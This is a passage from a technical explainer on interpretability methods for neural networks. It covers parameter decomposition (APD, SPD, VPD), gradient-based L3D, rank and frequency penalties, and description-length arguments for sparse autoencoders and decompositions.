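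The adversary may also be too strict because VPD masks each rank-one subcomponent separately and only later groups subcomponents into larger components. If A and B from the cancelling pair turned out to be two pieces of one component, there would be no reason to remove one without the other. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, so the component would be unimportant on that input, but VPD would have counted both pieces as important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this matters much in practice. Grouping subcomponents during training would avoid the problem.

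### Active circuits in the gradient

In April 2025, between APD and SPD, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, proposed a method that relies on gradients alone. Local loss landscape decomposition, or L3D, splits up the gradient instead of the weights. It compares the network's output on an input $x$ with a reference output $y_r$, usually the output on another randomly chosen input. The gradient

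$$G = \nabla_W D\big(f(x, W),\, y_r\big)$$

shows how small changes to the weights would move the output towards the reference or away from it. L3D looks for a set of directions in parameter space, which the paper calls subnetworks, such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct the gradient for any pair of inputs:

$$G \approx V^{\text{out}} \Lambda V^{\text{in}} G.$$

The matrix $V^{\text{in}}$ turns the gradient into one score per subnetwork. $\Lambda$ keeps the scores with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero, and $V^{\text{out}}$ turns the remaining scores back into a gradient. This procedure closely resembles a sparse autoencoder applied to gradients instead of activations. To measure how active a subnetwork is on one input, Chrisman and colleagues average the size of its score over many reference outputs.

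A subnetwork is therefore active if a small step along it would change the output, while a VPD subcomponent is active if removing it would. Take a network with two inputs and two weights, $y = 2x_1 + 0x_2$. On the input (1, 1), a small change to either weight has the same effect on the output, so the gradient has equal entries for both. L3D has to account for the second weight even though $x_2$ does not affect the output. Ablating that weight changes nothing, because it is already zero. The opposite happens with the inhibited neuron discussed earlier, which stays at zero when either contribution changes slightly. L3D would record no activity, although removing the inhibiting component would switch the neuron on.

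L3D's subnetworks also don't have to add up to the network's weights. They have a fixed length and no preferred sign, so removing one has no obvious meaning. Chrisman and colleagues instead move the weights some distance along a subnetwork and observe which outputs change.

This worked well in toy networks. On the pentagon network, five subnetworks each matched one feature. The reconstruction error was 19 percent, which Chrisman and colleagues link to interference between features. Moving the weights along one subnetwork's direction mainly changed the output for its own feature, and a large enough step could switch that output off. In a network with five hidden neurons that computed weighted sums of ten inputs, L3D found one subnetwork per input, with an error of 6.4 percent. The weights they read off from these subnetworks correlated strongly with the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$).

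Chrisman and colleagues then tested whether a local method could handle a more complicated function, using a deeper network that squared each of five inputs. Moving along a subnetwork still affected mostly the right output, and other outputs began to change only after large steps. But the reconstruction error was 32 percent, partly because L3D keeps a fixed fraction of the scores in each batch. That fraction was 10 percent in every experiment, which with five subnetworks is only half a subnetwork per input on average.

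They also split one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 subnetworks. Many seemed to correspond to simple patterns, such as predicting "a" after "Once upon" or "you" after "Thank". The evidence for these interpretations is the inputs on which each subnetwork was most active. The reconstruction error was 40 percent. In a block of an image classifier, the error was 23 percent, but many subnetworks were harder to interpret and 40 percent were never active.

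Chrisman and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that local gradients predict the effects of larger changes at all. They suspect this works because today's large networks have more parameters than they need, so the weights can move in many directions without much effect. A training method that packed circuits more tightly could remove this redundancy, and the circuits might then no longer be sparsely active. Ablation methods don't assume that the output changes at a constant rate, but they also rely on sparse activity.

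Another question in the paper is whether a decomposition should include circuits that are relevant to every output, described there as "scaffolding" for more specific circuits. APD, SPD and VPD have to include them because their components must add up to the network's weights.

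## Keeping each component simple

Parameter decomposition also has to keep each component simple. Otherwise, a decomposition could have the whole network as its only component and still add up to the weights and survive every ablation.

Counting active components even favours this useless answer. A merged component is important whenever either of its parts is, so merging never raises the count on any input. If one component closes brackets, another chooses pronouns, and each is independently important at 10 percent of positions, then an average of 0.2 components are important per position. Merging the two lowers that average to 0.19. By this count alone, the decomposed language model, with an average of 205 important subcomponents per position, looks far worse than the same model left whole as a single component.

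### Penalising rank

Braun and colleagues measure a component's complexity by its rank, added up over all the matrices it occupies. Ideally, APD would minimise the total rank of the components that are active on each input:

$$\sum_c s_c(x) \sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l}),$$

where $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $P_{c,l}$ is the part of the component in matrix $l$.

The rank penalty works together with the count. Suppose two rank-one mechanisms are each active on 10 percent of inputs and their sum has rank two. If they never run on the same input, the average count is 0.2 whether or not we merge them, but merging doubles the average active rank from 0.2 to 0.4, so the rank penalty keeps them apart. If they always run together, the average active rank is 0.2 either way, but merging halves the average count from 0.2 to 0.1, so the count favours treating them as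 one component.

Rank is a whole number, so it gives training no gradient to follow. Braun and colleagues replace it with a penalty on singular values, which are the strengths of the rank-one pieces in a matrix's singular value decomposition. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. Writing $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ for the singular values of component $c$ in matrix $l$, the penalty is

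$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x) = \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} \lambda_{c,l,m}^{\,p}, \qquad 0 < p < 1.$$

For a single matrix, the sum of these powers is its Schatten-$p$ norm raised to the power $p$. Compare two matrices that differ only in one sign:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ has rank one and singular values 2 and 0. $B$ has rank two, and both its singular values are 1.41.

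| Measure | $A$ | $B$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with $p = 2$ | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Penalty with $p = 1$ | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Penalty with $p = 0.5$ | 1.41 | 2.38 | 1.68 |
| Penalty with $p = 0.1$ | 1.07 | 2.07 | 1.93 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With $p = 2$, the penalty is the sum of the squared entries, so it is the same for both matrices. As $p$ falls towards zero, the penalty approaches the rank. Small values of $p$ also favor removing weak pieces completely, because even a singular value of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the penalty when $p = 0.5$.

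Unlike rank, the penalty also falls when a component gets weaker. In the pentagon network, the components APD learned were on average 11 percent shorter than the columns they represented. Braun and colleagues speculate that this shrinkage comes from a conflict between the penalty and the need to reproduce the output, perhaps because interference makes the output noisy.

Calculating singular values for every component at every training step would take too long. APD instead stores each component's part of a matrix as a sum of outer products, $\sum_m U_m V_m^\top$, and uses the length of $U_m$ times the length of $V_m$ in place of each singular value. This also penalizes inefficient ways of writing a matrix. For example, with $p = 0.5$, writing $A$ as two outer products, one for each column, gives a penalty of 2.38, while a single outer product gives 1.41. Training therefore tends to turn the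 stored vectors into the true singular vectors.

### Fixing the rank at one

A penalty only discourages high rank, and other losses can outweigh it. Braun and colleagues saw this in a two-layer toy network with 50 neurons that computed a separate function of each of 100 inputs. About one input was active at a time. With a quota of 1.28 components per example, APD spread some functions over several components. Lowering the quota to 1 reduced the spreading, but more components then represented two functions each. When the researchers instead limited each component to rank one in every matrix, a component could no longer fully represent two functions, so they could lower the quota without this side effect. Even at 1.28, the spreading almost disappeared.

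SPD permanently limits each subcomponent to a rank-one matrix. This mainly saves memory, but it also lets Bushnaq and colleagues drop the simplicity loss, because no subcomponent can become more complicated than that.

When each subcomponent has rank one, the number of active subcomponents equals their total rank. A mechanism of rank three counts as three subcomponents, so the importance-minimality loss already penalizes rank. Treating the whole network as one mechanism also no longer gives a short description, because the 24 matrices in VPD's language model have ranks of up to 768, and describing them all could take 18,432 rank-one subcomponents at every position.

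The drawback is that SPD can't represent a higher-rank mechanism, or one that spans several matrices, as a single object, so researchers have to group the mechanism's subcomponents afterwards.

### When a rank-one matrix does several jobs

Even a rank-one matrix can combine unrelated computations. Rank-one matrices usually add up to a matrix of higher rank, but not if they all read from the same direction or all write to the same direction. If two pieces both write to $u$, for example,

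$$u v_1^\top + u v_2^\top = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^\top,$$

which is again rank one.

In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues noticed subcomponents that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input had a strongly positive or a strongly negative dot product with the direction they read from. A small layer with a ReLU shows how this can happen:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

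The matrix on the left has rank one. It maps the input (2, 0) to (2, −2), which the ReLU turns into (2, 0), so only the first neuron is active. On (0, 2), only the second neuron is active. If the first neuron helps the model write legal text and the second helps it write computer code, we would want to split the matrix into the two pieces on the right, one for each neuron. But each of these inputs needs exactly one piece whether or not we split the matrix.

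Bushnaq and colleagues' clearest example comes from the ping pong construction, which has 64 rank-one circuits that run one at a time. The circuits fall into eight groups of eight, and the circuits in each group share exactly the same origin neurons or exactly the same target neurons, so each group sums to a rank-one matrix. These eight matrices reproduce all 64 circuits, and each matrix is important exactly when one of its eight circuits is running.

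Each input needs one subcomponent whether the network is described as 64 circuits or as eight groups, so the importance-minimality loss does not favour the 64 circuits. If two circuits in a group sometimes ran together, the loss would favour merging them, for the same reason it favours merging the bracket and pronoun components. A researcher studying one of the merged subcomponents would find it active in eight unrelated situations.

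### Penalising frequent use

VPD addresses this problem with a loss that makes a subcomponent more expensive per use the more often it is important. Let $N$ be the number of token positions in a training batch and $n_c$ the number at which subcomponent $c$ is important. If every causal importance is either 0 or 1, the frequency-minimality loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency-minimality}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c \log_2(1 + n_c).$$

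For intermediate values, the sum of $|g|^p$ over the batch replaces $n_c$. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm largely by experiment, though they also support it with an argument about how precisely one must specify a frequently used subcomponent.

VPD trained on batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, or 32,768 positions. A subcomponent that is important at half of them has $n_c$ = 16,384, whose base-2 logarithm is 14, so it adds 0.5 × 14 = 7 to the loss. If it is split into two subcomponents, each important at a different quarter of the positions, each has a logarithm of 13 and adds 0.25 × 13 = 3.25, for a total of 6.5. The average number of important subcomponents is 0.5 in both cases, but the split now lowers the loss. In the ping pong construction, if all circuits run equally often, separating the eight groups into 64 circuits lowers the loss from 12 to 9.

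As with importance minimality, splitting a subcomponent into halves that always run together has no benefit. Here it would double the loss from 7 to 14.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how often two circuits coincide. Suppose each is important at a quarter of the positions and that their sum has rank one. The language model's decomposition used a coefficient of 0.0002 for importance minimality and 0.0001 for frequency minimality. The table adds up both penalties, in units of 0.0001:

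| When the circuits run | Positions that need the merged piece | Penalty if merged | Penalty if separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 50% | 8.00 | 7.50 |
| Independently | 44% | 6.92 | 7.50 |
| Always together | 25% | 3.75 | 7.50 |

So with these settings, merging two independent circuits that are both this common would still give a lower total penalty than separating them. Separating them gives the lower penalty once each runs at less than about 12 percent of positions. This fits the purpose of the loss, which Bushnaq and colleagues designed for circuits that rarely run at the same position. The loss still doesn't handle frequent, independent circuits, although this matters only if their sum has rank one.

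The loss also penalizes mechanisms in constant use more heavily. It raises the penalty for keeping a subcomponent at every position from 0.0002 to 0.0017. A subcomponent that is important at only one position in the batch incurs a penalty of 0.0003 at that position. VPD still found subcomponents that matter almost everywhere, such as the pair that directs attention to recent tokens, but a mechanism in constant use has to improve reconstruction more to be kept.

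Bushnaq and colleagues advise starting with the coefficient at about half the importance-minimality coefficient and adjusting from there. If it is too low, they tend to get fewer subcomponents, each with too many unrelated uses. Raising it also increases the overall pressure towards sparsity, so the importance-minimality coefficient may need to be lowered.

The formula doesn't distinguish unrelated circuits from variants of a single rule. For example, a subcomponent might write "in France" whenever it reads one of ten cities, each with its own perpendicular direction. If every text mentions only one of these cities, ten subcomponents have a lower frequency loss than one, although many people would describe this as one rule with ten cases. This resembles feature splitting in dictionaries. The adversary limits such splitting when the pieces read from overlapping directions, and splitting was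 not a visible problem in the language model. But because splitting can lower the frequency loss, a low loss doesn't by itself show that the pieces are natural. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they are not confident their choice of loss is optimal.

### The same computation in more layers

Rank also depends on how a network divides its computation into layers. Consider a circuit that computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) - \mathrm{ReLU}(f - 1)$$

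from a feature $f$ in the residual stream. It needs two neurons. If both are in the same layer, one rank-one piece of the input matrix carries $f$ to both neurons, and one rank-one piece of the output matrix adds the result to $y$. Leaving out the biases, the circuit's total rank is two.

If the second neuron were in the next layer instead, the result would be the same, because the residual stream would carry $f$ there unchanged and each neuron would still add its part to $y$. But the circuit would then occupy four matrices and have a total rank of four. APD would penalise it more heavily, and SPD and VPD would count four subcomponents instead of two.

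Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure of simplicity that doesn't change when the same algorithm is laid out differently. They expect APD to have more trouble finding components that span many layers, and they saw a possible case of this in a network whose weights were set by hand to approximate four trigonometric functions. The network used ten neurons for each function, typically spread over two layers. In an example they picked from many runs, most of the weights in each component belonged to one function. However, two components were each missing their output weights in one layer, and those weights had ended up in other components. Braun and colleagues suggest that the simplicity penalty may have been too strong for weights that were alone in a layer. But APD may also have been difficult to train on hand-set weights, they add, so this isn't clear evidence against rank as the measure.

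### Simple pieces, complicated interactions

Simple matrices can still combine into a complicated computation. Suppose subcomponents A and B each contribute 1 to a neuron with a bias of −1.5. The neuron outputs 0.5 when both are active, but zero when only one is. We therefore have to consider A and B together. If they wrote to separate neurons, we could describe each on its own, even though the ranks and the number of active subcomponents would be the same. With ten subcomponents writing to the same neurons, there could be 1,024 combinations to consider.

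Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They ultimately want a short description of everything the network computes on an input, including its nonlinearities. VPD shortens only the description of the weights involved, which they call "merely a proxy measure".

A preliminary test estimated how much each subcomponent in a layer changes the way neurons respond to another subcomponent. It covered the matrices that feed the language model's neurons, with results scaled so that a subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1. In the first layer, most interactions between different subcomponents were much weaker than this. Many of the strong ones were between subcomponents in the same larger component, or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with almost all the others. The second layer had an especially large number of strong interactions, which may be a sign that its decomposition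 is faulty.

This is better than the worst case, in which every subcomponent interacts strongly with every other. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that ablation training helps, since it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if they all depend on one another. But they call the measure crude. For instance, it doesn't show how much an interaction affects the model's output.

### The search for a general measure

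Rank and frequency each rule out one way for a component to be too complicated. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be other ways that nobody has identified. They write that the field lacks "a principled, general-purpose measure" of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and list this as an open problem.

Braun and colleagues had earlier suggested that some variation of the local learning coefficient might replace rank. This quantity comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and describes how tightly a network's performance constrains its weights. Nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within some tolerance of the current loss form a region, and the coefficient describes how quickly the region's volume shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller.

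Suppose a network has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$. Making the tolerance 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller, so the coefficient is 1. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, $w_2$ can vary freely, and the settings form a strip of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The same change in tolerance then makes the area only 10 times smaller, so the coefficient is ½. The second loss constrains fewer weights, and in this sense the network is simpler.

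One could score a component with a version of the coefficient that applies to selected weights. This version is defined by how the loss changes as the weights vary, not by the ranks of separate matrices, so moving a neuron to the next layer wouldn't automatically make a circuit look more complex. Braun and colleagues suggested this speculatively, and VPD still relies on rank and frequency.

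## Description length as a common measure for both kinds of decomposition

Parameter decomposition has to weigh the number of active components against their rank, but the two have different units, and nothing so far determines how much extra rank is worth one fewer active component. Information theory offers a common unit, the bit. According to the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best account of some data is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the account and the data given the account. Researchers have applied this principle to both sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition, so it could in theory provide one criterion for both.

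### Two-part codes

In a two-part code, a sender first transmits a model, such as a dictionary, and then uses it to describe each item in a dataset so that a receiver can rebuild the data. A larger model takes more bits to send but may shorten every description.

Under the best possible code, an outcome with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so naming one of 1,024 equally likely items takes 10. The average over all outcomes is the entropy. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it is

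$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

Reporting whether an event happened takes an average of 1 bit if the event happens half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it happens 1 percent of the time.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a two-part code. The sender transmits the dictionary's directions once, and then the latents for each activation vector. The receiver adds up the directions to get an approximate copy of the vector. The encoder doesn't count towards the description length, because the receiver doesn't need it. Among the autoencoders whose error stays within a chosen tolerance, the best has the shortest description.

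If $L_0$ of the $D$ latents are nonzero, and the strength of each takes $B$ bits, the description length of one vector is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

The logarithm is the description length needed to name one latent. The true length can be shorter, because some latents are more common than others and the order in which the sender lists them doesn't matter.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to GPT-2's activation vectors, which have 768 numbers each, and use 7 bits per number. They compare an existing autoencoder with two extremes: sending the activations as they are, and using a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens.

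| Description | Active latents | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | none (768 numbers) | 5,376 |
| Autoencoder with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
| One entry per possible text | 1 | about 2,006 |

For the last case, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, but they get that figure by multiplying the two terms in the bracket, whereas their formula adds them. The autoencoder still has the shortest description. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it captures only 93 percent of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions are exact.

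These figures also leave out the dictionary, whose 25,000 directions take about 307 million bits at 16 bits per number. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token compared with raw activations, so it offsets the dictionary's size after about 77,000 tokens. On a large enough dataset, the dictionary is a negligible share of the total, which is why Ayonrinde and colleagues concentrate on the bits per token.

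That is only safe if the dictionary stays the same size as the dataset grows. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for each activation in a sample of a million tokens. Describing an activation then takes 20 bits to name its entry and 7 for its strength, far fewer than 1,405. But each entry is a list of 768 numbers, so the dictionary is a copy of the data. A researcher who looked only at the bits per token would choose it. Testing on new data also exposes the problem, and Ayonrinde and colleagues advise measuring the error on held-out examples when the dataset is small.

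Even when every bit is counted, a useless description can be shorter than a useful one. In the last row of the table, nearly all of the 2,006 bits specify the 128 tokens of the text. A receiver who had GPT-2 could compute the activations at all 128 positions from those tokens. The description would be exact and take less than 16 bits per token, but it would explain nothing.

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity: the explanation of several latents together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. A dictionary's linear decoder meets this requirement because each latent contributes its own direction regardless of the others, but rerunning GPT-2 on the text does not meet it.

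### Fewer active latents can take more bits

A wider dictionary usually needs fewer active latents for the same error, but each one takes more bits to identify. Suppose a wider version of the GPT-2 autoencoder needed 60 active latents instead of 65. By the formula, its description would be shorter only if it had fewer than about 87,000 latents in total.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this trade-off on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different widths and sparsities to the same error on test images, rounded the latents to about 5 bits each, and calculated the entropy of the rounded latents. The description was shortest at an intermediate width, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower dictionaries had many active latents, which looked like small fragments or blurred patterns. Wider dictionaries had few active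 latents, but these resembled whole digits.

So minimising bits led to reusable parts, while minimising L0 would have led towards memorised examples. However, the only evidence that the strokes are easier to interpret is a sample of pictures, and images of digits are much simpler than a language model's activations. The method also requires training many autoencoders and then choosing among them. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest adding the entropy to the training loss instead.

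A smaller example shows how the count and the bits can disagree about feature splitting. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10 percent of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each and activate both when both features are present. Or it can have three latents that never overlap, for A alone, B alone and the combination. The second dictionary always has the lower L0. The table gives the bits per input if the sender encodes each latent separately:

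| A and B both present | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Splitting, which adds a separate latent for a combination of features, lowers L0 but lengthens the description if the features are independent. It shortens the description once the features occur together often enough. Researchers can therefore use description length to decide when to split, which they can't do with L0.

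The rule depends on encoding the latents separately, which independent additivity justifies. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four cases (neither feature, only A, only B, or both), so encoding all the latents together would take the same number of bits per input with either dictionary. The larger dictionary would still have an extra direction to describe, so two latents would always give the shorter total description.

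Hierarchies are another exception. Suppose half of all inputs mention an animal, and half of those animals are birds. A conventional autoencoder can have one latent for birds and one for other animals, with an L0 of 0.5 and a description length of 1.62 bits. The sender can instead report whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. This takes 1.5 bits, although L0 rises to 0.75 because a bird activates two latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose dictionaries with this tree structure, which a penalty on L0 would not favour.

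### A code for mechanisms

In an appendix to the APD paper, Braun and colleagues derive an idealised version of their loss from the same principle. They start with rank-one components. On every input, the sender reports how much each component contributed to the output, using $\alpha$ bits per contribution, so reporting all $C$ components takes $C\alpha$ bits. If only a few contribute, listing just those is shorter, at $\alpha + \log_2 C$ bits each. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per contribution, the full list takes 8,192 bits, while a list of three active components takes 54 bits.

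Now suppose two of these components are always active together. Listed separately, they take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits. As a single component of rank two, they need only one name, so they take 10 + 16 = 26 bits. If they are never active together, merging them is a mistake, because an input that needs only one of them would then take 26 bits instead of 18. In general, the description length is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_c s_c(x)\Big(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big),$$

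where $s_c(x)$ is 1 if component $c$ contributes to the output on $x$ and 0 otherwise.

The first term counts active components and the second adds up their ranks, so minimizing the description length favors few active components and low ranks, as APD does. Removing one active component shortens the description as much as reducing the total rank by $(\log_2 C)/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is zero, merging all components into one gives the shortest description, and if it is very large, every component ends up with rank one. Braun and colleagues therefore describe $\alpha$ as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. In practice, they tune the weights on both terms and add the faithfulness loss separately.

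### Does a short code require simple components?

A reader questioned this derivation in the discussion below Apollo Research's announcement of APD, noting that APD calculates one attribution per component, whatever its rank. By that reasoning, the merged component above should take 10 + 8 = 18 bits, not 26, and the formula would no longer include rank.

One of the researchers replied that the idea was to encode the attribution of each rank-one piece separately, but admitted that this part of the mathematics was unsatisfying. Suppose Bob calculates the attributions and sends them to Alice. If Alice only needs to know which components to switch on, Bob can add up the attributions of each component's pieces before sending them, so sending them separately only makes sense if Alice needs them for something else. Perhaps she is studying how the network reached its output and has left the heavy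 calculations to Bob, but the researcher had not settled on an explanation. The reader still had the intuition that a short description of the attributions "definitely shouldn't impose constraints on the components themselves".

Without the rank term, the shortest description would again have the whole network as its only component and use 8 bits per input. The reader suggested that one could still penalise rank as a separate preference for simplicity, though this would make the theory somewhat less unified.

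In a later version of the code, the rank is useful to Alice. Bushnaq and colleagues describe VPD as a search for short descriptions that consist of the names of the important subcomponents and the subcomponents themselves. If Alice doesn't have the subcomponents, Bob must send their weights, and a component of rank two takes twice as many numbers as one of rank one. The rank term then measures how many weights she has to inspect, rather than the precision of an attribution.

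### The bits for one position in a text

In the language model that VPD decomposed, an average position needs 205 of the 9,972 live subcomponents. Listing them one at a time takes 13.3 bits each, or about 2,720 bits. But their order doesn't matter, and if every set of 205 is equally likely, naming the set takes only

$$\log_2\binom{9972}{205} \approx 1{,}440 \text{ bits}.$$

The sets aren't equally likely, though. A sender who knows how often each subcomponent matters can use shorter codes for the common ones. The query subcomponent that directs attention to recent tokens is important at 96.7 percent of positions, so reporting whether it is important takes only about 0.2 bits on average. Its partner in the key matrix is important at 99.8 percent of positions and takes 0.02 bits. Each adds about 1 to the count of active mechanisms, so permanent mechanisms look much less sparse when we count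 them than when we measure the information needed to list them.

The 1,440 bits also don't include the numbers that make up the subcomponents. A subcomponent consists of 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix and 3,840 in the larger matrices, so 205 of them contain between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, depending on which matrices they come from. At 8 bits per number, that is 2.5 to 6.3 million bits, more than a thousand times as many as the names take. But the count of numbers is only 1 to 3 percent of the 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices, so a reader who wants to understand one position has far fewer weights to inspect.

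The sender needs 15 to 38 million numbers to transmit all the live subcomponents once, which is roughly the size of the original matrices. Parameter decomposition therefore doesn't necessarily compress the model as a whole. It does shorten the description of any one position, or of any behaviour that uses few subcomponents, though that description is only approximate.

### Precision and frequency

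So far, we have assumed that every number takes the same number of bits. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the more often a subcomponent matters, the more precision it needs, and they use this to motivate the frequency-minimality loss.

Suppose subcomponent $c$ is important at $n_c$ positions in a batch, and rounding moves it a distance $\delta$ from its ideal value. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that this changes nothing at positions where the subcomponent is unimportant. Wherever it is important, it increases the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved, by about $a\delta^{\nu}$. They take $a$ and $\nu$ to be the same for every subcomponent and position. If the total increase over the batch must stay below $\varepsilon$, then

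$$n_c\, a\, \delta^{\nu} < \varepsilon.$$

Each extra bit of precision halves the rounding error, so $\delta$ is proportional to $2^{-b}$ when each number takes $b$ bits. Taking logarithms gives

$$b > \frac{1}{\nu}\log_2 n_c + \text{constant}.$$

If $\nu$ is 2, a subcomponent that matters four times as often must have half the rounding error, so it needs one more bit per number. Two is a natural value if the decomposition otherwise reproduces the model's predictions exactly, because the divergence is then at its minimum when $\delta$ is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues leave $\nu$ unspecified.

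If the sender has to transmit the subcomponent's weights each time it is important, the extra precision adds a term proportional to $n_c\log_2 n_c$ to the total description length. The frequency-minimality loss has the same form, except for the 1 inside its logarithm.

The two steps of this argument don't fit together well. Suppose we cap the total rounding error across all subcomponents instead of setting the same cap for each. If the sender transmits the weights at every use, adding a bit of precision to a subcomponent that is used 1,000 times lengthens the message 1,000 times as much as adding it to one that is used once. But it also prevents 1,000 times as much error, so the message is shortest when both have the same precision. If the sender transmits each subcomponent only once, common subcomponents should get more precision, but the extra bits then add only $\log_2 n_c$ to the total,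 not $n_c\log_2 n_c$.

The argument therefore gives a good reason to store frequently used subcomponents more precisely, but a weaker reason to use this exact form of the loss. Its other assumptions are also strong, since in practice changes to subcomponents treated as unimportant can affect the output, and rounding errors in many subcomponents could reinforce one another. The loss doesn't depend on this derivation, because Bushnaq and colleagues chose its form mainly by experiment.

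### Grouping subcomponents by description length

VPD's subcomponents each belong to a single matrix, but a mechanism can extend over several. To find groups that belong together, Bushnaq and colleagues minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is its total rank. A group counts as important whenever any of its members has a causal importance above 0.01.

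This is the same formula as APD's, but Bushnaq and colleagues interpret it in terms of two kinds of receiver. One gets the full dictionary of components and then a description of the whole dataset, so each use of a component takes only the $\log_2 k$ bits needed to name it. The other gets a description of a single position and has no dictionary, so the sender must include the weights. The first term favors sets of components that recur across inputs, which should make explanations easier to combine. The second favors using less machinery to produce any one output. No single receiver would need everything in the formula, so $\alpha$ expresses how much the researcher cares about each purpose.

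The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups. It usually picks at random from the five or so merges that give the shortest descriptions, because always taking the best one could lead to a poor overall grouping. Once everything is in one group, the researchers go back to the point where further merging began to lengthen the description.

Take two rank-one subcomponents that are important equally often, and let $q$ be the probability that one is important given that the other is. If there are many groups, merging the pair shortens the description when

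$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 9,972 groups, $\alpha$ sets the following thresholds:

| $\alpha$ | Merge if the other is important at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% of the time |
| 8 | 55% of the time |
| 60 | 90% of the time |
| 12,288 | 99.95% of the time |

A value of 8 would be reasonable if $\alpha$ were the precision of an attribution, as in APD. The last row is the size in bits of a rank-one piece of an attention matrix, which has 1,536 numbers at 8 bits each. Under that reading, almost nothing should be merged. So the principle doesn't determine how large a mechanism should be until someone decides what the receiver needs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ with the formula, and say they did not tune it carefully.

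Giving every group a name of the same length can also favor merging unrelated subcomponents. Each merge slightly shortens the names of all the other groups, which saves about 0.03 bits per position with 205 active subcomponents. Suppose two unrelated subcomponents are each important at 0.1 percent of positions, but never together. With $\alpha$ at 8, merging them adds only 0.016 bits per position to the rank term, so the total description length falls. Shorter names for frequently used groups would reduce this problem.

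The clustering also groups subcomponents only by whether they are important at the same position, but attention often connects different positions. For example, some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The query and key subcomponents of such a mechanism might never be important at the same position, so the algorithm would have no basis for grouping them. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the resulting groups, because most of the individual subcomponents were already easy to interpret.

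### Why the totals are not comparable

The GPT-2 autoencoder takes 1,405 bits per token and naming VPD's subcomponents takes about 1,440 bits per position, but the similarity is a coincidence. The autoencoder figure comes from listing latents one at a time, and would fall to about 1,100 bits if we ignored their order, as we did for the subcomponents. It also covers one activation vector in one model, while the VPD figure covers 24 matrices in another model, with a different kind of error.

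More importantly, the bits describe different things:

| Code | Bits for each input describe | What the receiver can rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | names and strengths of the active latents | an approximate activation vector |
| APD's idealised loss | names and attributions of the active components | a list of what contributed to the output |
| VPD, one position on its own | names and weights of the important subcomponents | an approximate output, given the text |

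A parameter decomposition's receiver needs the text, because weights produce an output only when applied to an input, while an autoencoder's receiver doesn't, because the latents already contain what the text contributed to the activation vector. The principle can rank two autoencoders with the same error, or two ways of grouping the same subcomponents, but it can rank an autoencoder against a parameter decomposition only when both describe the same data to the same accuracy.

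Choosing the model's output as the common object wouldn't be enough, because a receiver with the text and the original weights could compute the output exactly without any further bits. The names of components are useful because they identify which parts to study. In both approaches, then, the number of bits estimates the reader's effort, which depends on what the reader already has and what they want to understand.

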